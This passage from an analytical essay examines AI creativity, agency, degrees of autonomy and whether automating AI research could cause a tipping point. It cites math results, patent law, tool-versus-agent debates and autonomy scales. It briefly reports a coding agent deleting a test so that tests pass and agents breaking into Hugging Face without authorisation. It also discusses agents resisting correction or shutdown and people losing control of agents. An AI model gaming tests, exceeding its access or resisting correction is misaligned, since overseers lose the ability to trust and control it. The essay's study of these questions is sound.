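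People chose the problems, and OpenAI's researchers organised the output. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American nearly every result came from one agent responding to one prompt. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two results that didn't follow the usual procedure, one of which people edited to make it easier to read. OpenAI hasn't published the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much help they contained. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, thinks people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until others can use the model to replicate the results.

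The checking was still far from complete in October. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Engadget wrote that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release had confirmed the results, but IBTimes Australia reported that they hadn't endorsed them.

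Lean can show that a proof is correct, but not that it is new or interesting. A model might reproduce an argument from an obscure paper, and Lean would accept it. Evidence of originality must come from specialists who know the literature. Some of this evidence is favourable. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a mathematician who praised its ingenious ideas. OpenAI claims in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the disproof has already inspired further work. If so, one machine-made idea has led to others, as in Turing's supercritical mind.

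A more striking result followed in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function closely linked to the prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled its 17 million lines of code, two independent tools had compared its final theorem with the standard statement, and several separate programs had checked the proof.

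The result is therefore secure, but how to divide the credit between Alpöge and Claude is unclear. Alpöge steered the research for months. He credits Claude with at least one specific idea, the length of a chain of mathematical steps called theta lifts, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admits he hasn't mastered much of the mathematics around the proof, so some of the ideas probably weren't his. But this is one person's account of work with his employer's product, and the Lean communities congratulated only him.

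One of OpenAI's manuscripts claims that the same function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies this, so the proof also shows that the claim is true, whether or not OpenAI's argument for it is sound.

### Who discovered the enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's biologists had asked Claude to find interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents then searched a DNA database for 21 hours, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. They selected 20 candidates, and one agent found a repeating pattern of DNA next to an unusual enzyme gene. It filed a report, and people then did the laboratory work.

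The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing, but nobody yet knows what the new system does. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme and claimed only the pattern beside it as new.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said his group had studied the same systems for four years and found the pattern more than a year earlier. They hadn't published it, but they had used Claude regularly for the past three years and shared unpublished drafts and data with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that journalists reviewed messages and other documents that seem to support this account. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in California, also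 said many people in the field knew about the systems.

If Mestre is right about the dates, Claude's discovery wasn't historically creative. It could still have been psychologically creative, unless Mestre's material reached the model in training. Anthropic denies that it trained Claude on users' conversations, and Mestre says he can't show that it did. He told CNN he thinks it more likely that people who already knew a lot directed the search more closely than Anthropic's announcement suggested. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes but didn't describe the exact prompts they used.

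Outside biologists disagree about how much the agents contributed. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that using judgement about what was interesting in the data was a real change from analysing a dataset on request. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin called it the kind of needle-in-a-haystack search that AI does well, and pointed out that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. Both could be right. The agent showed a small amount of scientific judgement in recognising something worth reporting, but experts had already decided where it would search.

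### What the law decides

Patent and copyright offices have to decide who originated a work, because somebody has to own the rights. The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler forced them to consider machines. He applied for patents in many countries on a food container and an emergency light, and named his AI system DABUS as the inventor. In 2022 a US appeals court ruled against him because American patent law requires an inventor to be an "individual", which the judges took to mean a human being. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in 2023. South Africa granted a patent in 2021, but its patent office doesn't check whether applications meet the substantive requirements.

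Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture, listing another of his systems as the author. A US appeals court rejected this in March 2025. It found that the Copyright Act requires a human author, partly because the Act links the duration of copyright to the author's lifetime and provides for the author's heirs, neither of which makes sense for a machine.

These judges never investigated whether Thaler's systems had originated anything. They largely accepted his description of the facts and ruled that, even if it was true, a machine couldn't be an inventor or author. The US patent court expressly declined to consider what it called "metaphysical matters". The cases therefore settle who may hold rights, and a parliament could change that rule even if the machines stayed the same.

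The US Patent and Trademark Office's guidance of November 2025 follows the same approach. It replaced guidance from 2024 based on whether a person had made a significant contribution to an invention developed with AI. The office now treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment, and asks whether a person conceived the invention. Conception means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Someone who reads a finished invention in a model's output could have trouble patenting it, because it isn't clear that anyone has conceived it in the legal sense.

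The rule also gives patent applicants a reason to emphasise what people contributed to a discovery. A company promoting its model has a reason to play that contribution down, so neither description is neutral evidence of where an idea came from.

### Research taste

AI research rarely has a proof checker, so it depends heavily on research taste. Boden wrote in 1998 that one of the main difficulties for creative programs was evaluating their own ideas, especially ideas that changed the rules.

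Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something close to this. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data that a model for tables was built on. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional compute to produce a paper on each. The original authors then graded the results:

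| Criterion | Personas paper | Paper on changes in data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Originality wasn't their worst problem, and it was the personas paper's highest score. Both research teams found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the teams' own early ideas.

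The agents mostly went wrong in judging those ideas. They began with their most ambitious hypotheses, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them within hours when the results were poor. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again with a new approach. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, though that agent used up its budget too early.

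Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Two of them, Kapoor and Narayanan, had argued that AI is a normal technology. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research. However, the graders' complaints were specific, and the AI reviewers had made many of the same ones. The experiment is decent evidence that mid-2026 agents lacked taste on problems of this kind, but it gives little indication of how long that will last.

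### Whether the loop needs new ideas

A feedback loop can run for some time on unoriginal improvements. A hundred gains of 1% multiply to a factor of about 2.7, and none of them requires a brilliant idea. Agents are already good at this kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of small language models, where a program scores each attempt. They also concede that the open-ended research they tested may not be what limits AI progress. If it isn't, agents could keep improving code, data and training settings while people supply the occasional large idea.

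However, gains like these have limits. AlphaEvolve's kernel could never have saved more than about 5% of Gemini's training time, and other parts of a training system have similar limits. Once agents have found most of the improvements an existing design allows, further progress requires a different design. The transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, was one such change. It processes all the words of a passage in parallel, while the leading language systems before it mostly worked through them in order. Better tuning would have made the older networks faster, but it wouldn't have turned them into transformers. If only people can make changes of this size, the long-run pace of progress will depend on them, however quickly AI does the rest.

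Running more experiments might make up for some lack of taste. A researcher whose ideas work one time in five needs about five experiments for each success, while an AI system whose ideas work one time in fifty needs about fifty. If experiments need little compute, the AI can run more of them, as AlphaEvolve does. If each one occupies much of a company's compute, the AI makes a tenth as much progress with the same chips. Taste therefore matters most if compute and research labour are complements, which is also the case in which a software explosion is hardest to sustain.

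Developers might also be able to train taste directly. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI judge of research could supply the scores for reinforcement learning, as tests do for code. In their main experiments, the agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft through some fifteen rounds of revision, and the human experts rejected both papers too. This agreement doesn't show that the AI reviewer has taste, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. To find out, someone would have to give it strong unpublished papers mixed in with weak ones.

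## Directing its own work: tools, agents and degrees of autonomy

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested chose their own hypotheses and dropped them without asking anyone, but people had set the questions, the budget and the deadline. Commentators who say that AI has turned from a tool into an agent rarely specify how much of its own work a system has to direct, or what makes something an agent.

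### Three definitions of agency

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that something has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. His standard example is a chess program. It is impractical to predict the program's next move by tracing the currents in its chips or working through its code by hand. But a good player who assumes that the program "wants" to win can often guess the move by looking for the best one.

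A thermostat barely passes this test, because it is just as easy to say that a switch closes below 20 degrees as to say that the thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. Dennett's approach is hard to avoid with a coding agent. Nobody can read its model like a program, so an engineer who supervises the agent has to ask what it is trying to do. For example, if the agent is told to fix a bug and deletes the test that exposes it, "it is trying to make the tests pass" predicts its behaviour better than "it is trying to fix the bug".

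Dennett's test depends partly on what the observer finds convenient. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test based on experiments. Roughly, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that blocks a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example is a mouse on ice with a square on either side of it. The mouse reaches the side it aims for with probability p and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q. If the mouse aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is

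pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

| Situation | p | q | Chance if it aims right | Chance if it aims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| Mouse usually slips | 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that learns of either change and starts aiming left is an agent by this definition. To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenters can give it cheese regardless of its final position. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position was only a means of getting cheese.

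A thermostat by itself fails the test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps working as before. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process adapts, but the finished model generally doesn't, because its parameters no longer change.

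Chess programs can fall on either side. Suppose stalemate, which is now a draw, became a win for the player who forced it. A program that searches ahead using a list of rules would aim for stalemates as soon as someone edited the list. A program that picks moves from learned patterns, without searching, would play as before until its developers retrained it. One could object that editing the list changes the program itself rather than just informing it. Kenton and colleagues accept that the result of their test depends on which variables the modeller includes.

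A current coding agent also has a frozen model, but it can adapt without retraining. If its input includes a warning that the usual test command now deletes customer data, the agent will normally look for another. It therefore seems to pass the test by itself, at least when it responds to such information.

Many people would still call the coding agent a tool because it has no goals of its own. This is the most demanding of the three definitions, and the hardest to state. If a goal is only one's own when it didn't come from outside, people may not qualify either, since evolution and upbringing shaped their goals. Always pursuing the same goal isn't enough, because a chess program always plays to win and can't do anything else. A better definition requires that a system could pursue other goals but keeps to its own even when its instructions conflict with them. A coding agent mostly adopts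 whatever goal the user gives it. Training also gives it some tendencies that persist across tasks, such as refusing to write malicious software, but its developers chose those.

| System | Dennett's test | Causal test | Goals of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely passes | Passes only together with its designers | No |
| Chess program | Passes | Depends on how it chooses moves | No |
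| Coding agent | Passes | Seems to pass | Only in a weak sense |

For Harari to be right that AI is an agent, it has to meet only Dennett's test or the causal one, but to have the free will Gawdat talks about, it has to meet the most demanding definition. Bruiger (2018) warns that words borrowed from conscious human experience make it harder to find any threshold between a mechanical tool and an autonomous agent. The table supports his point, because the same coding agent counts as a tool or an autonomous agent depending on what "goal" means.

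### Four meanings of "autonomous"

Even people who agree that something is an agent can disagree about how autonomous it is, because the word covers at least four abilities:

- working for a long time without help
- choosing the method
- choosing the goal
- resisting correction, which means acting to stop people from changing the system or switching it off

A system can work for a long time without choosing its method. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe an agent that can only use a calculator but runs constantly in the background, processing many calculations without supervision. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and act on it, and they call this agent high in autonomy but low in agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for advice has more agency and less autonomy.

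A system can also choose its method but not its goal. When a Claude agent found out why Anthropic's training jobs were crashing, it chose which settings to test, but an engineer had decided that the crashes needed fixing. Freedom over methods can be dangerous even when the goal is harmless. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation while pursuing their assigned task. A search for an effective way to complete the assigned task is enough to explain such behaviour, though it may look like evidence of a new goal.

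An AI system can choose its own goals without resisting correction. Voyager, a research system from 2023, used a language model to play the video game Minecraft. It proposed its own next task, such as mining a new material, but had no mechanism to prevent its operators from stopping it. Its designers had asked for as many different discoveries as possible, and it chose goals only within that larger one. Agents do this whenever they divide a task into parts, because each part is a method for completing the whole task and a goal for the steps within it.

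Resistance can occur without the other abilities too. A computer worm may disable antivirus software and copy itself to new machines, although its author chose its purpose and methods.

A capable agent might learn to resist correction because it can't finish its task if someone switches it off. Kenton and colleagues analyse a related case, in which a person can override the agent's decision before it takes effect. They find that an agent generally does worse if it ignores what it knows about the override. A good planner therefore has a reason to take correction into account, but whether it cooperates or resists depends on its goal. It might simply choose actions its supervisors are likely to accept.

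*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) divides authority according to who carries out tasks, who breaks them into parts, who starts them and who may change the collaboration itself. An AI system with permission to change the collaboration could reduce the human role without disobeying anyone, though this is easy to mistake for resistance.

### The proposal to build only tools

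In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that developers could avoid many of the dangers of agents by building AI that gives advice but doesn't act on it. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but only displays them. He can reject a route or ask for another.

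*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky, who described the difference as two versions of a short program. Both begin by calculating which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then explains the action and its likely consequences to the user, while an agent carries it out. An AI asked to prevent human suffering might find that it could either kill everyone or cure all diseases. A tool would describe both plans, and a person could reject the first. Karnofsky thought a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone, and that people should expect general AI to work as a tool by default.

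Yudkowsky replied that most of the difficulty remains even if the system only gives advice. It would still have to work out what the user wants, predict the effects of actions, find a good plan and explain it. Even the explanation would be difficult. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves by examining far more sequences of moves than any person could review. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might not even be able to check how the protein would fold.

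Rewarding the AI for accurate predictions wouldn't solve this. Yudkowsky adapts an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI replies that death is certain. The patient gives up and dies. The prediction is accurate, the disease is gone and the treatment costs nothing. Advice alone can therefore do harm if the system selects it by the wrong standard.

He also pointed out that planning can require invention. People needed decades of mathematics and new programs to show that any position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. A tool that planned better than people would have to do original computer science and write code. An advisory system could therefore contribute to self-improvement by suggesting a better design for an AI.

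The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished four classes in *Superintelligence* (2014). The examples here are recent and only approximate, since he was writing about systems far more capable than people:

| Class | What it does | Rough present-day example |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | A chatbot with no access to other software |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | A coding agent |
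| Sovereign | Pursues broad, long-range aims without waiting for commands | None in general use |
| Tool | Performs a function without being an agent with goals | Route-planning software |

Bostrom doubted that the classes other than sovereigns were automatically safe. An oracle might steer its users towards easy questions, or influence events to make them easier to predict. Software that wasn't meant to be an agent might find a dangerous plan if its search for a solution was powerful enough.

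### Why tools might turn into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues partly on economic grounds that tools would lose to agents even if the tools were safe. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, faster software can at best double the system's speed, so the owner has a reason to remove the supervisor. Most customers also want a result more than advice about how to get it. A passenger, for example, would often choose a self-driving car over good directions.

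Human supervision may also stop adding much. Gwern describes a form of chess in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the computer chose most of the moves and people selected among its suggestions. By about 2007, in this account, human mistakes such as clicking on the wrong square increasingly decided games.

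Gwern also claims that agents will be more intelligent, because a system learns faster if it can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think. One simple argument for this is that an agent can always behave like a tool by only giving advice, so the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool. This assumes that the agent can learn when not to act, and it doesn't show that the advantage is large or worth the risk. Gwern also uses "action" very broadly, to include a neural network's choice of which parts of its input to focus on, which is very different from the actions in the world that Karnofsky wanted to leave to people.

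By 2026 the economic prediction had held up well, with companies selling agents for programming, research and using a computer. Firms including Amazon and Microsoft were advising the US standards agency NIST on how to secure agents, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Most respondents wanted NIST to extend existing rules rather than start from scratch, which suggests that they regarded agents as ordinary products.

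The time that approval takes helps to explain why. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents asked for permission once an hour, and a person needed one minute to decide, the company would need 500 people on duty at all times just to answer the requests. It could reduce that number by letting agents ask less often, but then the agents would make more decisions alone.

Karnofsky was right that a very general AI system could work without any lasting project of its own, which many of his critics had doubted. The first such systems were chatbots that could write, translate, program and explain. His distinction between calculating and acting also holds, since the same model can either suggest a command or run in a loop that executes it. But this makes an advisory system easy to turn into an agent, and he was wrong to expect developers to stop at advice.

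Yudkowsky's warning about checking has also held up, since human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic. His warning about manipulative advice is harder to judge because it mainly concerned systems that plan far better than people, and present-day chatbots are weak evidence about those.

The claim that agents learn better has mixed support. Reinforcement learning improved reasoning, but models acquired most of their general knowledge by predicting text. This fits the detailed version of the argument better than the simple claim, because Gwern had called reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could imitate agents after learning only from text. A system may therefore pick up agent-like behaviour even if its developers did not intend to build an agent.

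### Self-improvement without a self-directing agent

Karnofsky and his critics mostly discussed a single system that either advised or acted. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argues that advanced AI could instead take the form of many services, each performing a limited task with limited resources. Together they could eventually do everything people want from a general AI. He calls this model comprehensive AI services.

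His example is translation. A translation service takes in one text and produces another. It might benefit from superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but it has no need to make plans about the future of the world. Developing a better translation system is also a limited task, so another service could do that. Drexler applies the same reasoning to AI research as a whole. In simplified form, a self-improving collection of services could work like this:

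1. One service proposes changes to a training method.
2. Another writes the code and runs small experiments.
3. A third compares the results and selects the best change.
4. A fourth trains a new model with that change and tests it.
5. Developers use the new model to improve all four services, and the process begins again.

The collection of services in this loop improves as a whole, though no single service redesigns itself or has a goal beyond its current task. Drexler thinks this is a more direct route to an intelligence explosion than an agent that rewrites itself, which would be harder to build. Any technique that would let an agent improve itself could also help ordinary developers, and they would probably use it first.

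People would still have a role, but not necessarily at every step. Drexler separates basic research, such as finding better algorithms, from building products. He thinks basic research could be fast and safe with little human guidance. Building products takes much more guidance, because people have to specify what they want and judge whether they got it.

If Drexler is right, an intelligence explosion doesn't need a creator in the sense of a self-directing agent. The equations for the feedback loop are consistent with this, because they don't depend on who chose the goal. Good's docile machine wouldn't have chosen its own purposes either, but the explosion Drexler describes doesn't have to come from a single machine.

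In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) doubts that work divides so neatly. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote his essay. He couldn't see how separate services for understanding an idea and writing about it would share that impression. AI research has a similar problem. A training run might fail because of the data, the code, the chips or some combination, and a service that saw only one of them could easily miss the cause.

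Ngo also argues that many services would need the same mental skills, so it would be more efficient to combine them in one system. Events have mostly supported him, since AI companies now use one general model for translation, programming and research instead of building a separate system for each. But Drexler defines services by what they do, not by how developers build them. Ten agents running the same model can still each have a limited task with its own budget and end point. So although the models are more unified than Drexler's picture suggests, much of their use still resembles a collection of services.

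Another objection is that something has to decide which services to use, combine their results and change the plan when one fails. Ngo thinks this overseer would need broad knowledge of the world and would have to follow complex plans for long periods, which makes it look much like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid. Drexler could divide the overseer into smaller services too, but this raises the same question of whether they would work as well as a unified system.

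Competition might also push people out of decision-making. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, Ngo sees little reason to keep the executive, and a company might end up giving its combined services an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler accepts that machines may take over fast decisions in markets and battles, but he thinks strategic decisions are different because more is at stake, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice. His argument is persuasive where mistakes would be serious and there is time to think, but less so for a company that believes a rival is only weeks behind.

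Even a collection of limited services may behave as one agent. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common design for reinforcement learning, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts the reward they will bring. In a detailed model, these are two agents, an actor that follows the critic's advice and a critic that tries to predict accurately. A less detailed model of the same system has only one agent, which tries to obtain the reward. Inspecting each service separately could therefore miss a goal that the whole system pursues.

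These objections weaken Drexler's hopes for safety more than his claim about improvement. The services may be slow if the work doesn't divide well, and people may lose control of an overseer or a combined system that acts like an agent. But none of the objections shows that a single AI system must choose its own purposes before the feedback loop can start.

### Scales in place of a single line

Since autonomy has several parts and each comes in degrees, researchers often use a scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank for the remote control of undersea vehicles. The best-known successor is the scale for self-driving cars. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which depend on the role left to the user. They illustrate the levels with a request for research on the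 economic impact of generative AI:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises pages while the user plans the work | Controls every step |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the work with the user | Edits the plan or takes over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for expertise and preferences | Pauses it and requests changes |
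| 4 | Approver | Asks only when stuck or before important actions | Approves, refuses or supplies a password |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything alone | Reads the activity log or uses an emergency off-switch |

The model and its tools are the same at every level. Feng and colleagues therefore argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can be at level 1 if it has to wait for instructions, and a weak one can be at level 5 if its task is simple. On this view, an AI system remains a tool, however intelligent it becomes, until somebody lets it work alone.

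The proposed test for measuring autonomy makes the separation between autonomy and capability less clear. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then allows more and more human involvement until the agent reaches a required success rate. Suppose the requirement is 90%, and an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks alone, 75% with approvals and 92% with regular advice, which would put it at level 3. With a better model, the same agent might reach 90% alone and move to level 5, although nobody had changed its design. The five levels describe how much autonomy the designers allow, but the test measures how much the agent could use successfully, which depends on its capability.

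This difference also affects claims about which agents already exist. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. But an agent that completed every task in an easy evaluation without help would count as level 5 in Feng and colleagues' proposed test. Both can be true, because an agent may be fully autonomous on a narrow set of tasks and need constant help on others.

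A scale shows changes that a division between tools and agents hides. An agent that moves from level 2 to level 4 takes over most of its user's work, even if people called it an agent at both levels. The step from 4 to 5 can be much smaller. Feng and colleagues consider an agent that earns money on its own about as risky as one that first needs a single click of approval. A user who approves everything without reading it is in practice an observer, whatever the designers intended.

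The five levels mostly measure how long an agent works without help and how freely it chooses its methods. Even at level 5, the user makes the original request and the off-switch works, so the scale doesn't cover an agent that chose its own purpose or disabled the switch. For correcting a system, a yes-or-no test of whether somebody can stop it is often more useful than a scale, because that is the urgent question in an emergency.

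Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent. A thousand agents could all be at level 1, waiting for orders from an operator that is itself an AI at level 5. Every agent except the operator would look like a tool, and no person would be directing the daily work. To find out how much people still control, one has to treat the whole system as the agent and the people outside it as its users.

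## Whether crossing the line would change the pace of progress

An AI that directs a thousand agents could put them to work on the next AI model. If none of that work required a person, the system would be a creator in the third sense, a builder of its own successors. This sense is closest to Good's argument, which depends on machines that design machines.

AI companies disagree about how much of the work AI must do for the process to count as "recursive self-improvement". According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic uses the term for a model that builds its successor fully autonomously. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* defines it as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". Recursive self-improvement has already begun by OpenAI's definition, but not by Anthropic's.

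But the threshold claim is also a causal claim that progress speeds up because AI has crossed the line from tool to autonomous creator. Whether that is true depends on what kind of line it is.

### Markers, tipping points and triggers

People use "threshold" for at least three different things:

- A marker is a point on a scale that somebody picks, such as the 50% success rate in METR's time horizon.
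- A tipping point is where behaviour changes sharply, as when water freezes or a nuclear reaction starts to sustain itself.
- A trigger is where a precaution falls due, such as the river level at which a town closes its floodgates.

A threshold can be a useful trigger for action even if nothing changes abruptly when it is crossed. Suppose the town closes its flood gates when the river reaches four metres. The river behaves much the same just above four metres as just below, but houses flood at five metres and the gates take hours to close. If the river starts to rise faster, the town needs a lower trigger. Similarly, an AI company that needs six months to prepare a safeguard has to start at least six months before the danger arrives. If progress becomes three times as fast, those six months will bring as much progress as 18 months did before, so the company has to start when its AI is less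 capable.

Several proposals for governing AI use triggers of this kind. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. It would set these thresholds partly by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Perplexity by itself doesn't show at what point a model becomes dangerous. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

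The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes an "if-then" rule for automated AI research. If the research passed a threshold, incentives would shift compute and staff from risky activities to others, such as running existing models and finding new applications for them. GovAI also suggests a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, so the trigger would be the pace of progress.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's argument that there is a "critical size" of complexity for machines that build other machines. Below that size, a machine can only build machines simpler than itself, but above it, each machine can build a more complex one, and the process can become explosive.

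Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models have a similar threshold, and that crossing it requires introspection, by which they mean the ability to form a sufficiently complete description of oneself and use it to simulate and change one's own operation. They cite evidence that current models are below the threshold. Models that repeatedly revise their own answers stop improving after a few rounds, and sometimes get worse when they have no outside feedback. Successive models trained on too much AI-generated text also deteriorate. But Zhang and colleagues present the threshold as a hypothesis and have no single scale on which to locate it.

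Their evidence is mostly about models working without enough outside information. An AI company can get that information from test programs, new experiments and people. People build better models every year without fully understanding their own brains or what happens inside the models. An AI doing research could do the same by changing the training code, then training and testing a successor. Introspection may therefore matter a lot for a program that rewrites itself, and much less for one that builds a separate successor.

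### The case for a sharp change

A better argument for a tipping point starts from the work that people still do. Suppose AI does a share f of the work of building the next model, and does it s times as fast as people. People do the rest at their old speed, and no two parts of the work overlap. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − f) years for the human part and f/s years for the AI part, so

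speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who applied it to computers with several processors. If a project used to take 100 days and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast, the AI part takes 8 days and the human part still takes 20. The project then takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast as before.

| Share done by AI | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI almost instant |
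|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No human limit |

In the last column, the final few percentage points of AI's share increase the speed-up far more than all the rest, so early gains are a poor guide to later ones. Suppose AI's share starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a month. The speed-up reaches fivefold after 80 months, twentyfold after 95 and a hundredfold after 99. A month later, human work no longer limits the pace.

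Full automation also strengthens the feedback loop. Suppose a new generation of AI works 20 times as fast as people, when the last one worked 10 times as fast. If AI does 80% of the work, the overall speed-up rises only 17%, from 3.6 to 4.2. If AI does everything, the speed-up doubles. As long as people do a fixed share of the work, each doubling of AI's speed helps less than the one before, and the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − f), where f is the share AI does. A loop that fades when people do a fifth of the work might keep accelerating when they do none. Removing the last human tasks could therefore be a tipping point that raises the returns parameter from below 1 to above it.

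This is the strongest argument for the threshold claim, but it works only if AI is very fast at every task, including the last ones it takes over. If AI is just ten times as fast as people, raising its share of the work from 95% to 100% increases the overall speed-up from 6.9 times to 10 times, which would matter a great deal but would not on its own be an explosion.

The argument also concerns who does the work, and people can keep authority while doing very little of it. Suppose a project used to take 200 days and a person now spends one day on it, choosing the goal at the start and approving the model at the end. That person does 0.5% of the original work, so the project can still become up to 200 times faster. The AI remains a tool in the sense that a person sets its purpose. Removing the person would barely change the pace until the rest of the work was extremely fast. However, one day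 is probably far too little for proper supervision, and more careful checking would lower that maximum.

One of Anthropic's three scenarios describes a similar future, The Decoder reports. People keep control of the direction, while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each person would produce 100 to 1,000 times as much, so by Amdahl's law people could do at most 1% of the original work in the first case and 0.1% in the second. Anthropic thinks it is on this path. In the other two scenarios, the trend stalls, which Anthropic considers unlikely, or AI takes over the whole process.

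### The case against a sharp change

Estimating f is hard, even for one company on one day. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) tries to list everything that research staff at a frontier company do. The list has more than sixty tasks in six groups, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Epoch AI rated how far AI had automated each task and called the ratings quite subjective.

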